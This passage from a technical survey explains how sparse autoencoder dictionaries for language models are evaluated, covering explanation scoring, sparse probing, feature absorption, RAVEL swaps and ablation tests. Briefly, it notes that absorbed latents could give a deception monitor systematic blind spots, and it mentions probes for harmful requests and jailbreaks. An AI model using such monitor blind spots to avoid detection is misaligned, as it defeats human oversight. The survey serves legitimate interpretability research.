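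This doesn't make the test stricter. A person who read "text about games and sport" and then saw the same passages as the judge would also score about 97.5%.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines whether a judge needs to read the description. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of latents, stores past fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small. Passages that did not activate the latent had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for passages that did. A rule that counted the marked tokens, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, scored 0.969 without any description, while the language-model judges scored 0.838.

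The judges do not seem to have relied on this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule scored no better than chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. In another test, on freshly cut passages, a commercial model's simulated activations correlated with the true ones at 0.33 when it read the right description and 0.01 when it read a shuffled one. So judges can use the description, and Chen does not claim that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without the description. SAEBench's passages are unmarked, so counting marks would not work there, but the 71% score for always answering "none" is a similar baseline.

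The score also depends on choices unrelated to the dictionary. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four scores while varying the text, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these choices affected every score more than the SAE's design did. Detection was the most stable score, while fuzzing was unreliable under all four changes, even though it had agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study.

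### Harder tests

The simplest fix is to replace the random passages with ones that are easy to confuse with the right ones. EleutherAI proposed using passages that activate neighbouring latents, which have similar directions in the dictionary. The chess latent's neighbours might fire on poker or football. If all the non-activating passages were about those topics, "text about games and sport" would fit every passage in the test, and the judge's score would drop from 97.5% to 50%. Paulo and colleagues report that a significant fraction of existing descriptions cannot distinguish a latent from its close neighbours. Two similar latents can fire on the same passage, which complicates the test, and EleutherAI had not fully accounted for this.

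Another option is to have a language model write new passages from the description and count how many activate the latent. If a latent activates on chess openings, the description "games and sport" would fail this test because most of the new passages would be about something else. In EleutherAI's trial with 300 GPT-2 latents, a significant fraction of descriptions did not produce passages that activated the latent, though this may have been partly due to the model writing the passages.

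Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generate new text directly from a latent's activating passages, without first writing a description of the latent. If the passages are all about chess openings, the latent should also fire on new text about chess openings. They found that many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire on the new text, even though human raters confirmed that it resembled the original passages. An ordinary detection test cannot reveal this fault because it takes its active passages from text where the latent has already fired.

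All these tests concern the text that activates a latent. Some latents are easier to understand from what they make the model write. For example, Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that leads the model to produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and it scored only 0.6 on detection. For such latents they propose intervention scoring. They change the latent while the model writes, and then ask a second model how probable the description is given the resulting text. The score is the average increase in the description's log-probability compared with text that the model wrote undisturbed:

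$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{description} \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{description} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Interventions should be compared at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. At equal strength, latents from a trained SAE scored higher than random ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so judging a dictionary only on the text that activates its latents would underrate latents like the one for reputation. Huang and colleagues found the reverse problem in GPT-2 XL. When they replaced the values of well-described neurons with the values those neurons took on other inputs, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts through to the model's output.

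### Concepts without a latent

Even a perfect test of this kind would not directly measure coverage, because it averages only over the latents in the dictionary. The earlier example of ten clean latents for a layer with forty concepts would get the maximum score.

Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 live latents with an average score of 0.80, and we delete the one for Arabic script, which scores 0.95. The average of the remaining latents' scores falls by about 0.00001. If the deleted latent had scored 0.65, the average would have risen by the same amount. SAEBench would usually not detect either change because its sample of 1,000 latents would probably not have included the deleted one.

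Dead latents also go unscored, and which latents count as dead depends on the text. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on 10 million tokens from one dataset, compared with 1% on another that was closer to the training data. Researchers who score only the latents that fire on the first dataset would leave out thousands that fire on the second.

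The average can even fall when coverage improves. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a neuron might represent a concept for which people have no word, and the same could be true of a latent. Adding a latent for such a concept would make the dictionary more complete, but the explainer would describe it poorly, which would lower the average. Researchers can also choose directions purely because they are easy to describe. Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL to raise their scores, and reached an average of 0.718 on a test where that layer's neurons averaged 0.147. High scores are also possible when there is little to find. Chen cites two studies in which SAEs with random directions, or trained on random networks, scored close to ordinary ones.

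A missing concept need not lower the scores of the latents that cover for it. The 512-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues lacks the finer base64 distinctions that appear in wider dictionaries, but its broad base64 latent still has an obvious and accurate description, "base64 text". Harder test passages would not lower that latent's score, because the description fits it.

To penalize a dictionary for missing concepts, a score has to average over concepts instead of latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They start from attributes that people have labelled in pictures, such as a bird's striped belly, and search the dictionary for the latent or small group of latents that best matches each one. An attribute without a good match lowers the score, but only if someone has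 labelled it.

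## Probes for concepts that people have labelled

*k*-sparse probing is the usual way to average a dictionary's results over concepts in language models. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a labelled concept, such as whether a review is positive. A *k*-sparse probe uses only *k* of the dictionary's latents. If it is accurate when *k* is 1 or 2, the dictionary has one or two usable latents for that concept.

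### Three collections of tasks

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues run each text through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens. They compare each latent's mean on positive examples with its mean on negative ones, keep the *k* latents with the largest differences, and train a logistic regression on those. The score is the regression's accuracy on new examples. Suppose the task is to detect French. One latent averages 0.90 on French text and 0.02 on other text, and another averages 3.0 and 2.9. A probe with *k* = 1 uses the first latent because its difference is larger, 0.88 against 0.1.

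The suite has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The tasks cover a person's profession in a biography, the category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of a file and the topic of a news story. Karvonen and colleagues train probes on one, two or five latents, and focus on the results for one latent.

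Gao and colleagues used 61 tasks and tried every latent. For each task they trained a separate one-latent probe on each latent $i$ and recorded the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, $w$ and $b$ are the two fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the probe's output into a probability. The value $z_i$ is the latent's value before the SAE sets any values to zero. A latent can therefore score well partly because $z_i$ differs between texts on which the latent never fires. A person reading the latent's activations would not see those differences.

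*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection, with 113 datasets that form the basis of the benchmark sae-probes. Some of the tasks are hard, such as telling which headlines ran on the front page. The probes use only the last token of each text, mostly with 16 or 128 latents. They are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

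| Collection | Tasks | Latents per probe | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 61 | 1 | Single activation channels |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 35 | 1, 2 or 5 | The same number of activation channels |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 | Mostly 16 or 128 | Classifiers that use the whole activation |

An activation channel is one of the numbers in the activation. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, probes on raw channels scored 0.65 in SAEBench, and every SAE did significantly better. Gao and colleagues also found that latents did better than channels, and their GPT-4 dictionaries' scores improved throughout training even though it used no labels. So SAE training gathers labelled concepts into single latents. But raw channels are a weak baseline. If the superposition hypothesis is right and concepts lie along directions spread over many channels, no single channel should detect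 them well.

### Which missing concepts lower the score

If one latent detects French with 95% accuracy and the next best with 70%, deleting the first lowers the score on that task by 25 percentage points and the average over 35 tasks by 0.7 points. The drop in the average is small, but it is far larger than the effect of one rare concept on explained variance, and the 25-point drop is obvious in the individual task scores.

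Deleting the latent for base64 text would not change the probing score, because no task in SAEBench tests for base64. At *k* = 5, the 35 probes use at most 175 latents. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, one could delete all the others, more than 99.7% of the dictionary, without changing the score.

Probing therefore tests coverage only for the concepts on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these are a small subset of what a language model encodes, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". The lists also overrepresent concepts that are common and easy to name, like languages and topics. If dictionaries tend to learn common concepts first, they will cover a larger share of such a list than of the model's concepts overall.

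Two dictionaries with the same average accuracy can cover different shares of the labelled concepts. One could average 80% by detecting every concept with 80% accuracy, and another by detecting 60% of them perfectly and guessing on the rest. Only the second has clean latents for most of the labelled concepts. To measure coverage from probing scores, researchers would have to choose a minimum accuracy and count the concepts that reach it.

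### Choosing the best of many latents

The wider the dictionary, the more likely a probe is to find a latent that scores well by chance. On 1,000 examples, half of them positive, a latent unrelated to the concept has an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of 65,536 such latents, if they were independent, would be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, or 57%. With only 100 examples, it would reach about 72%.

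Researchers can remove this kind of luck by choosing the latents on one set of examples and testing them on another, where a useless latent scores about 50%. But this does not help when the label correlates with something irrelevant throughout the dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues included a task of telling text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single latent had an AUC of 0.82 on this task, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Another latent had an AUC of 0.78 for identifying headlines published during the Obama administration, although it seemed to fire on strings of numbers.

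The more latents a dictionary has, the more likely one of them is to match a quirk. This also makes it unfair to compare latents with raw channels, since a layer of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 channels and the widest SAEs trained for SAEBench have 28 times as many latents. A fairer baseline is a dictionary of the same width that has learned little or nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly frozen dictionaries perform almost as well as trained ones in probing.

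### Annotated images and words with several meanings

Klotz and colleagues build such a baseline into their score for image models. They use photographs of birds with 312 annotated attributes, and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They build each attribute's group of latents one at a time, always adding the latent that best matches the images still unaccounted for, and stop at three or when another would not help. They measure the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the images activating the latents that have the attribute) with recall (the share of images with the attribute that activate them):

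$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. A latent that fires on 60 of them and on nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. If a second latent fires on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 10 birds without striped bellies, the pair has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9.

The MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. Untrained SAEs with random weights scored steadily higher as their width grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE before comparing dictionaries. After the subtraction, wider SAEs did not always score higher. On the bird photographs, two of the four SAE designs peaked at 256 and 512 latents. All four scored well below ordinary probes trained on the whole activation.

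The average weights every attribute equally, so missing a rare one lowers the score as much as missing a common one. Purple underparts, for example, appear in very few of the photographs. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed them, and Klotz and colleagues think the SAE had too few examples to learn the attribute.

Other latents failed because they were too broad. The best match for orange upperparts responded to orange birds in general, and three of its four top images showed birds that were orange underneath. A match can also be a coincidence, so Klotz and colleagues had an image generator change one attribute at a time in bird photographs and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as they should. Latents in wide TopK SAEs often failed this test, even though the MATCHScore had kept rising with width up to 2,048 latents.

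In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi and colleagues look for overly broad latents in language models using pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank", in either the same sense or two different ones. If a dictionary separates meanings, different latents should activate when the senses differ. In their tests, designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily separate senses better.

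### Feature absorption

A latent can match a concept on most inputs but systematically miss it on others. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this with the first letters of words. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the model can spell and which activated a separate latent instead.

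The sparsity penalty causes this. Every "short" starts with S, so a token of "short" involves both concepts. Suppose their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, $s$ for the letter and $t$ for the word, and the activation is $s + t$. A dictionary with one latent for each concept reconstructs it exactly with two active latents, whose values sum to 2. But the SAE can change the direction of the "short" latent to $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$. If the S latent stays off, the "short" latent then reconstructs the activation by itself with a value of about 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

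The encoder can keep the S latent from firing on "short" by giving it the weights $s - t$, so that it computes 1 for other words beginning with S and 0 for "short". Reconstruction is perfect either way, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss on "short" is 0.14 when the S latent doesn't fire and 0.2 when it does.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four true features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered each feature when the features occurred independently, but it learned the arrangement above when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

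To check that the same thing had happened in Gemma, they trained an ordinary probe for "starts with S" and compared its direction with the latents' directions. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity with the probe of only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually did, so it added about as much of the S direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

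Their absorption rate counts such cases across the alphabet. For each letter, they first find the main latents by k-sparse probing, adding another latent only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", which they do not regard as a fault. They then collect the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect also points slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine above 0.025) and has an effect clearly larger than that of any other latent. The rate is

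$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If the probe is right about 500 words, and the main latents miss 60 of them, 40 of which meet the test, the rate is 8%. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate, because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents together encode the letter. The test also fails in Gemma 2 2B's layers after the 17th, because the model has already copied the letter to a later token by then, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

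Karvonen and colleagues therefore changed the measure for SAEBench. They drop the ablation and calculate how much of the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}{\sum_{\text{other}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p) + \sum_{\text{main}} a_i\,(d_i \cdot p)}$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ its direction and $p$ the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute 3 units and other latents 1, the score for that word is 0.25, and if the main latents contribute everything, it is 0. This version works in every layer and includes partial absorption. But in SAEBench's settings, any other latent with a positive contribution counts, so latents whose directions happen to overlap with the probe's can raise the score.

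A latent can get a high probing score despite absorption. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of words that start with S and on no others. On a balanced test it is right 97.5% of the time, which most people would take to mean that the dictionary covers the concept. But its misses are systematic, and it may never fire on "short", for example. Someone who used a latent like this to monitor a model for biased or deceptive behavior could miss the same cases every time.

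The absorption rate would not do much better at detecting a missing concept. If we deleted the latent for words starting with S from a finished dictionary, few of the words missed as a result would count as absorbed, because no other latent would have been trained to detect those words in its place. The measure finds cases where a concept's existing latents fail to fire, and only for first letters, where spelling gives the correct labels.

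Some evidence suggests that much wider dictionaries fill these holes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a sufficiently large SAE with the right sparsity should learn both the general concept and the specific one. They tested this using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into single vectors. On hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, the general concept became harder to find as width grew, then easier again. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption get worse between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but in a different kind of model, so it is unclear whether wider SAEs would reverse it there.

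### Ordinary probes do better

Latents beat raw channels, but a person who already has labelled examples would train a probe on the whole activation instead. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether also having an SAE helps such a person. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five standard kinds of classifier, then measured its AUC on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options.

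With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, unbalanced classes, or up to half the labels randomly flipped. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected them to do better under these harder conditions, where a few meaningful latents might be less misleading than thousands of raw numbers.

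They did worse when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not fire on the French phrase. An English-only test would have counted the concept as covered, even though the dictionary only had a latent for the English phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the SAE probes beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also combine information from several tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* allows that some future form of SAE may be useful even if current ones are not.

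Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on one set of requests and jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new requests. A probe using the best single latent could not fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of request. The team cited these results and parallel work by others when it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

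A sparse dictionary may do worse than an ordinary probe on a labelled concept even if it has captured the model's own concepts. The probe uses labels to build whatever direction the task needs, but the model may not represent harmful intent, or being front-page news, as a single concept. Smith and colleagues list this as one possible explanation for an SAE doing worse than a probe. The others are that the SAE learned the relevant concepts badly, that it lacks some of them, or that its latents represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones.

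In one experiment, they trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. On the training requests, its AUC was only 0.0009 lower than that of a probe on the original activations. Nearly all the information needed for those requests had therefore survived, but no single latent held enough of it, so the dictionary did much better on sufficiency than on coverage. On the new requests the gap was 0.048, which suggests that the SAE had also discarded something that matters for generalization.

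### Looking for concepts nobody has listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these experiments test dictionaries on the wrong task. In probing, a person names a concept and uses the dictionary to detect it. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for, and that most of the field's positive results come from such cases.

One example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions gave more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE did, and human raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers used latents to show that a language model writing a rhyming couplet represented the word "rabbit" before it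 began the line ending in that word.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses some examples of its concept would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract readers. Researchers can then label the headlines for protests themselves and test the hypothesis without the latent.

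SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody has thought to train a probe for, which is a good reason to consider them useful even though ordinary probes beat them. Smith and colleagues themselves had some success with this. They found a latent that fired on question marks, and from it they learned that their harmless requests included questions while their harmful ones were all instructions. They might not otherwise have noticed this flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues recovered their punctuation quirk without an SAE, by looking at which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe. But they concede that such a probe gives one direction per task, whereas an SAE can separate several.

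A dictionary's coverage of concepts matters more for discovery than for detection. Suppose 200 concepts affect whether people click on a headline, and the dictionary has usable latents for 120 of them. Checking each concept the dictionary suggests against the data will remove the false ones, but it can't reveal the other 80. When a labelled concept is missing, a low probing score gives a warning, but a researcher who relies on the dictionary to supply the list of concepts gets no warning.

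Labelled concepts can still serve as a sample of the model's concepts. If a dictionary lacks a good latent for a third of the concepts that people can name, there is little reason to expect it to do better on the ones they can't. By this reasoning, the results for harmful intent and purple underparts also count against using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, even though both of these are known.

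The theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also predicts which concepts a dictionary will miss. If the dictionary is too small, it should learn the most common concepts in its training text and leave out the rest. Finding rare concepts would therefore require either a much wider dictionary or training text in which they are common. Smith and colleagues tried the second approach by fine-tuning their SAEs on chatbot conversations, which closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

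## Tests that edit the latents and watch what changes

A probe can show that a latent fires when a concept is present, but not that the model uses the latent. To test this, researchers change the latent's value while the model runs, as Bricken and colleagues did when they ablated their latent for Arabic script. If this changes the output in the same way as changing the concept would, the model was using that latent's direction.

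To make an edit, researchers encode the activation $x$ into latent values $h$, change some of them to get $h'$, and put the decoded result back into the model. Decoding is never exact, so many researchers also add back the original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The new activation is then

$$x' = x + \sum_i (h'_i - h_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. Lowering one latent from 3 to 0 subtracts three times its direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Besides ablating latents, researchers can swap them, which means copying their values from another text, or steer with them, which usually means setting them unusually high.

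### Turning Paris into Tokyo

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, use swaps to test whether an interpretability method can change one fact about something without changing the others. Their benchmark covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
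| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

They test a model mainly on facts it already gets right. For Llama 2 7B, they kept 400 to 800 entities of each type, and the model completed 94–97% of the remaining prompts correctly.

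Suppose we want to find the latents for a city's country. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the chosen latents' values on "Tokyo". We then run it on "Paris is in the country of" and replace those latents' values on "Paris" with the recorded ones. If we chose the right latents, the model should answer "Japan". If we make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

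The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value. The Isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The final score, called Disentangle, is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The table shows how three invented edits would score on three prompts.

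| Prompt | Wanted answer | Swap some latents | Swap all latents | Swap none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | Japan | Japan | Japan | France |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese | French |
| Paris is on the continent of | Europe | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| **Cause** | | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **Isolation** | | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| **Disentangle** | | 75% | 50% | 50% |

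An edit can score 50% by changing everything or nothing, so only a score above 50% is evidence that the method has separated the attributes.

A perfect score may also be impossible. Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If the model stores two attributes together, no dictionary can separate them. It is therefore fairer to compare a dictionary's score with the best supervised method's score than with 100%.

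### How SAEs scored on RAVEL

The best method in the original paper was a form of distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts with random directions, swaps the part of the activation that lies along them, and adjusts the directions until the model gives the wanted answers. The multi-task version also trains on the prompts whose answers should stay the same.

Averaged over the five entity types, multi-task DAS scored 60.1% on entities it had not seen in training and 65.6% on new wordings of the prompts. The SAE scored 48.6% and 46.8%. Making no edit would have scored about 48%, since Llama 2 7B already answered about 95% of the prompts correctly.

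The separate results for new cities show that the SAE failed in different ways on different attributes:

| City attribute | SAE Cause | SAE Isolation | Multi-task DAS Cause | Multi-task DAS Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0% | 40.4% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Continent | 15.2% | 82.5% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Language | 5.0% | 91.8% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Time zone | 13.6% | 91.1% | 62.4% | 92.9% |

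Swapping the latents for country usually changed the country, but it often changed other attributes too. Swapping the latents for language changed hardly anything. DAS could change the language about half the time, so the layer did contain a direction for it.

The dictionary may still have had latents for language, because the researchers may have swapped the wrong ones. They trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the latents, then swapped the latents it weighted most. This selects latents that correlate with the attribute, whether or not the model uses them. The SAE was also small, with 16,384 latents, and the researchers did not add back its reconstruction error.

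Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, replaced the classifier with a mask that they trained on the swaps. The mask has one adjustable number, $m_i$, for each latent. During training, the latent's new value is a mixture of its values on the two cities:

$$h'_i = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,h_i^{\text{Paris}} + \sigma(m_i/T)\,h_i^{\text{Tokyo}}$$

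Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a temperature that the researchers gradually lower. If $m_i$ is 0.5, the mixture contains 62% of Tokyo's value when $T$ is 1, but more than 99.9% when $T$ is 0.05. So by the end of training, the mask swaps each latent either completely or not at all.

Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could correctly name. DAS scored about 95% in the first seven layers, and a mask on the model's ordinary neurons scored about 70%. The best SAE, from OpenAI, only matched the neuron mask. In the two layers the paper reports in detail, the other three scored between 39% and 64%.

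Poor reconstruction explains some of these low scores. When the researchers replaced layer 1's activations with reconstructions without making any swap, one SAE preserved about half of the model's knowledge of the cities, another preserved almost none, and the OpenAI SAE preserved 95%. So a dictionary can do badly on RAVEL because it lacks sufficiency, even if it has clean latents for the attributes.

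Karvonen and colleagues also use a trained mask in SAEBench. They test three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They train the mask on 7,000 examples, using half to train it to change the target attribute and half to preserve the others, and test it on another 3,000. They leave out the reconstruction error because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. A combination of DAS and a mask reached 0.87, which they use as an estimate of the best achievable score.

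### What the mask can hide

A trained mask makes the test fairer to the dictionary, because a low score is less likely to result from a bad choice of latents. But it also makes high scores harder to interpret, since the mask learns from labelled examples and can select any number of latents.

In layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the mask for country swapped 1.5% of the OpenAI SAE's latents, which would be about 250 in a dictionary of 16,384. Only about 2% of the latents fired on the cities, so the mask covered roughly 70% of those that did.

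The mask may need many latents, because a dictionary would probably have separate ones for France, Japan and so on, and the mask has to swap them all. The edit got the country right 95% of the time but the continent only 51% of the time, so it was closer to replacing Paris with Tokyo than to moving Paris to Japan.

A dictionary with no clean latents could get a similar score. One of the four dictionaries in the earlier example copied the coordinates of the activation, so masking its latents would do about as well as masking neurons. In GPT-2 small, masking neurons scored about 70%, as good as the best SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* likewise found that partly frozen dictionaries score about as well on RAVEL as fully trained ones.

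The score also depends little on any single value of an attribute. RAVEL's cities are in 158 countries, so if a dictionary had no latent for Japan, swaps involving Japanese cities might fail, but most others would be unaffected. The average Cause score might fall by only a few points.

### Removing a concept from a classifier

Karvonen and colleagues argue that swap and steering tests are too easy to pass, because changing a few important latents can change the output even when many others also carry the concept. Suppose 60 latents each contribute 1 unit of evidence that a biography is about a woman. Setting one latent to contribute −100 units would reverse the conclusion, but ablating 20 of them (setting them to zero) would still leave 40 units of evidence. Ablation removes the concept only if the researchers have found nearly all the latents that carry it.

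Two tests based on ablation each measure completeness (whether a small set of latents captures a whole concept) and isolation (whether different concepts have different sets of latents).

The first is spurious correlation removal (SCR), which automates a method by Marks and colleagues in which a person chose the latents. One version uses biographies of professors and nurses:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender, because gender predicts the profession perfectly in these examples.
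2. Train a second classifier to predict gender, and find the latents that contribute most to its output.
3. Set those latents to zero, and run the first classifier on the edited activations. The test biographies include men and women in both professions, so relying on gender no longer helps.
4. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy before the edit and with that of a classifier trained directly on the profession without the bias.

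The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If the biased classifier is right 65% of the time, the unbiased one 95%, and ablation raises the biased one to 80%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. The score is lower if ablation misses some of the gender latents, which leaves some of the bias in place, or if it removes latents that also carry information about the profession, which makes the classifier worse at its real task.

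SAEBench uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the unwanted signal. It tests ablations of 5 to 500 latents, and the main results use 20, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for a person to inspect.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), doesn't need a biased dataset. Researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, architect and attorney. They ablate the latents that contribute most to the dentist probe, and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. They then repeat this for each class. Suppose the losses, in percentage points, are:

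| Latents ablated | Dentist probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Architect | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| Attorney | 1 | 7 | 10 |

The score is the average drop in probe accuracy for the class whose latents were ablated, minus the average drop for the other classes. The averages are (30 + 20 + 10)/3 = 20 and (2 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 7)/6 = 3, so the score is 17 points, or 0.17. The attorney latents are the least complete, because the attorney probe still works fairly well without them. They are also poorly isolated from the concept of an architect.

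Scores on both tests fall when the dictionary is missing a concept being tested. Suppose we delete every latent for gender from a dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues usually add the reconstruction error back in these tests, so the information about gender moves into the error, and ablating latents can't remove it. The classifier stays biased, and the SCR score on the biographies falls towards zero. Deleting the latents for dentists would lower the TPP score in the same way.

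But these tests can detect a loss on only a few concepts. In SAEBench, SCR tries to remove only gender and sentiment, and TPP covers five professions and five product categories. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary is missing a concept. For example, a wide dictionary could cover all of gender but split it into separate latents for pronouns, titles and many women's names, so ablating 20 latents may not be enough to remove it.

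Both are strict tests of where the dictionary puts information that a probe can read. Unlike RAVEL, they do not show whether that information affects what the language model writes, because they measure changes in a probe's output, not the model's. SAEBench computes both from stored activations without running the rest of the model, so they take about 6 and 2 minutes per SAE, compared with 45 for RAVEL.

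SAEBench's unlearning test measures how suppressing latents changes the model's answers. It suppresses latents, when they fire, that are active on text about a hazardous area of biology but rarely on ordinary text. A dictionary scores well if the model gets worse at questions on that subject but remains almost as accurate on unrelated ones, such as history and geography. Gemma 2 2B answered questions well enough to use only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the result depends on a single subject. The test also targets the whole subject at once, and broad latents could suppress it even if the dictionary lacked latents for many of the concepts within it.

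### Latents against neurons

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison between SAEs, neurons and supervised directions beyond facts about cities. For each task, they wrote down a simple procedure the model might follow, such as finding the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question and then copying its letter. They then swapped parts of the activation between two questions and checked whether the model's answer changed as the procedure predicts.

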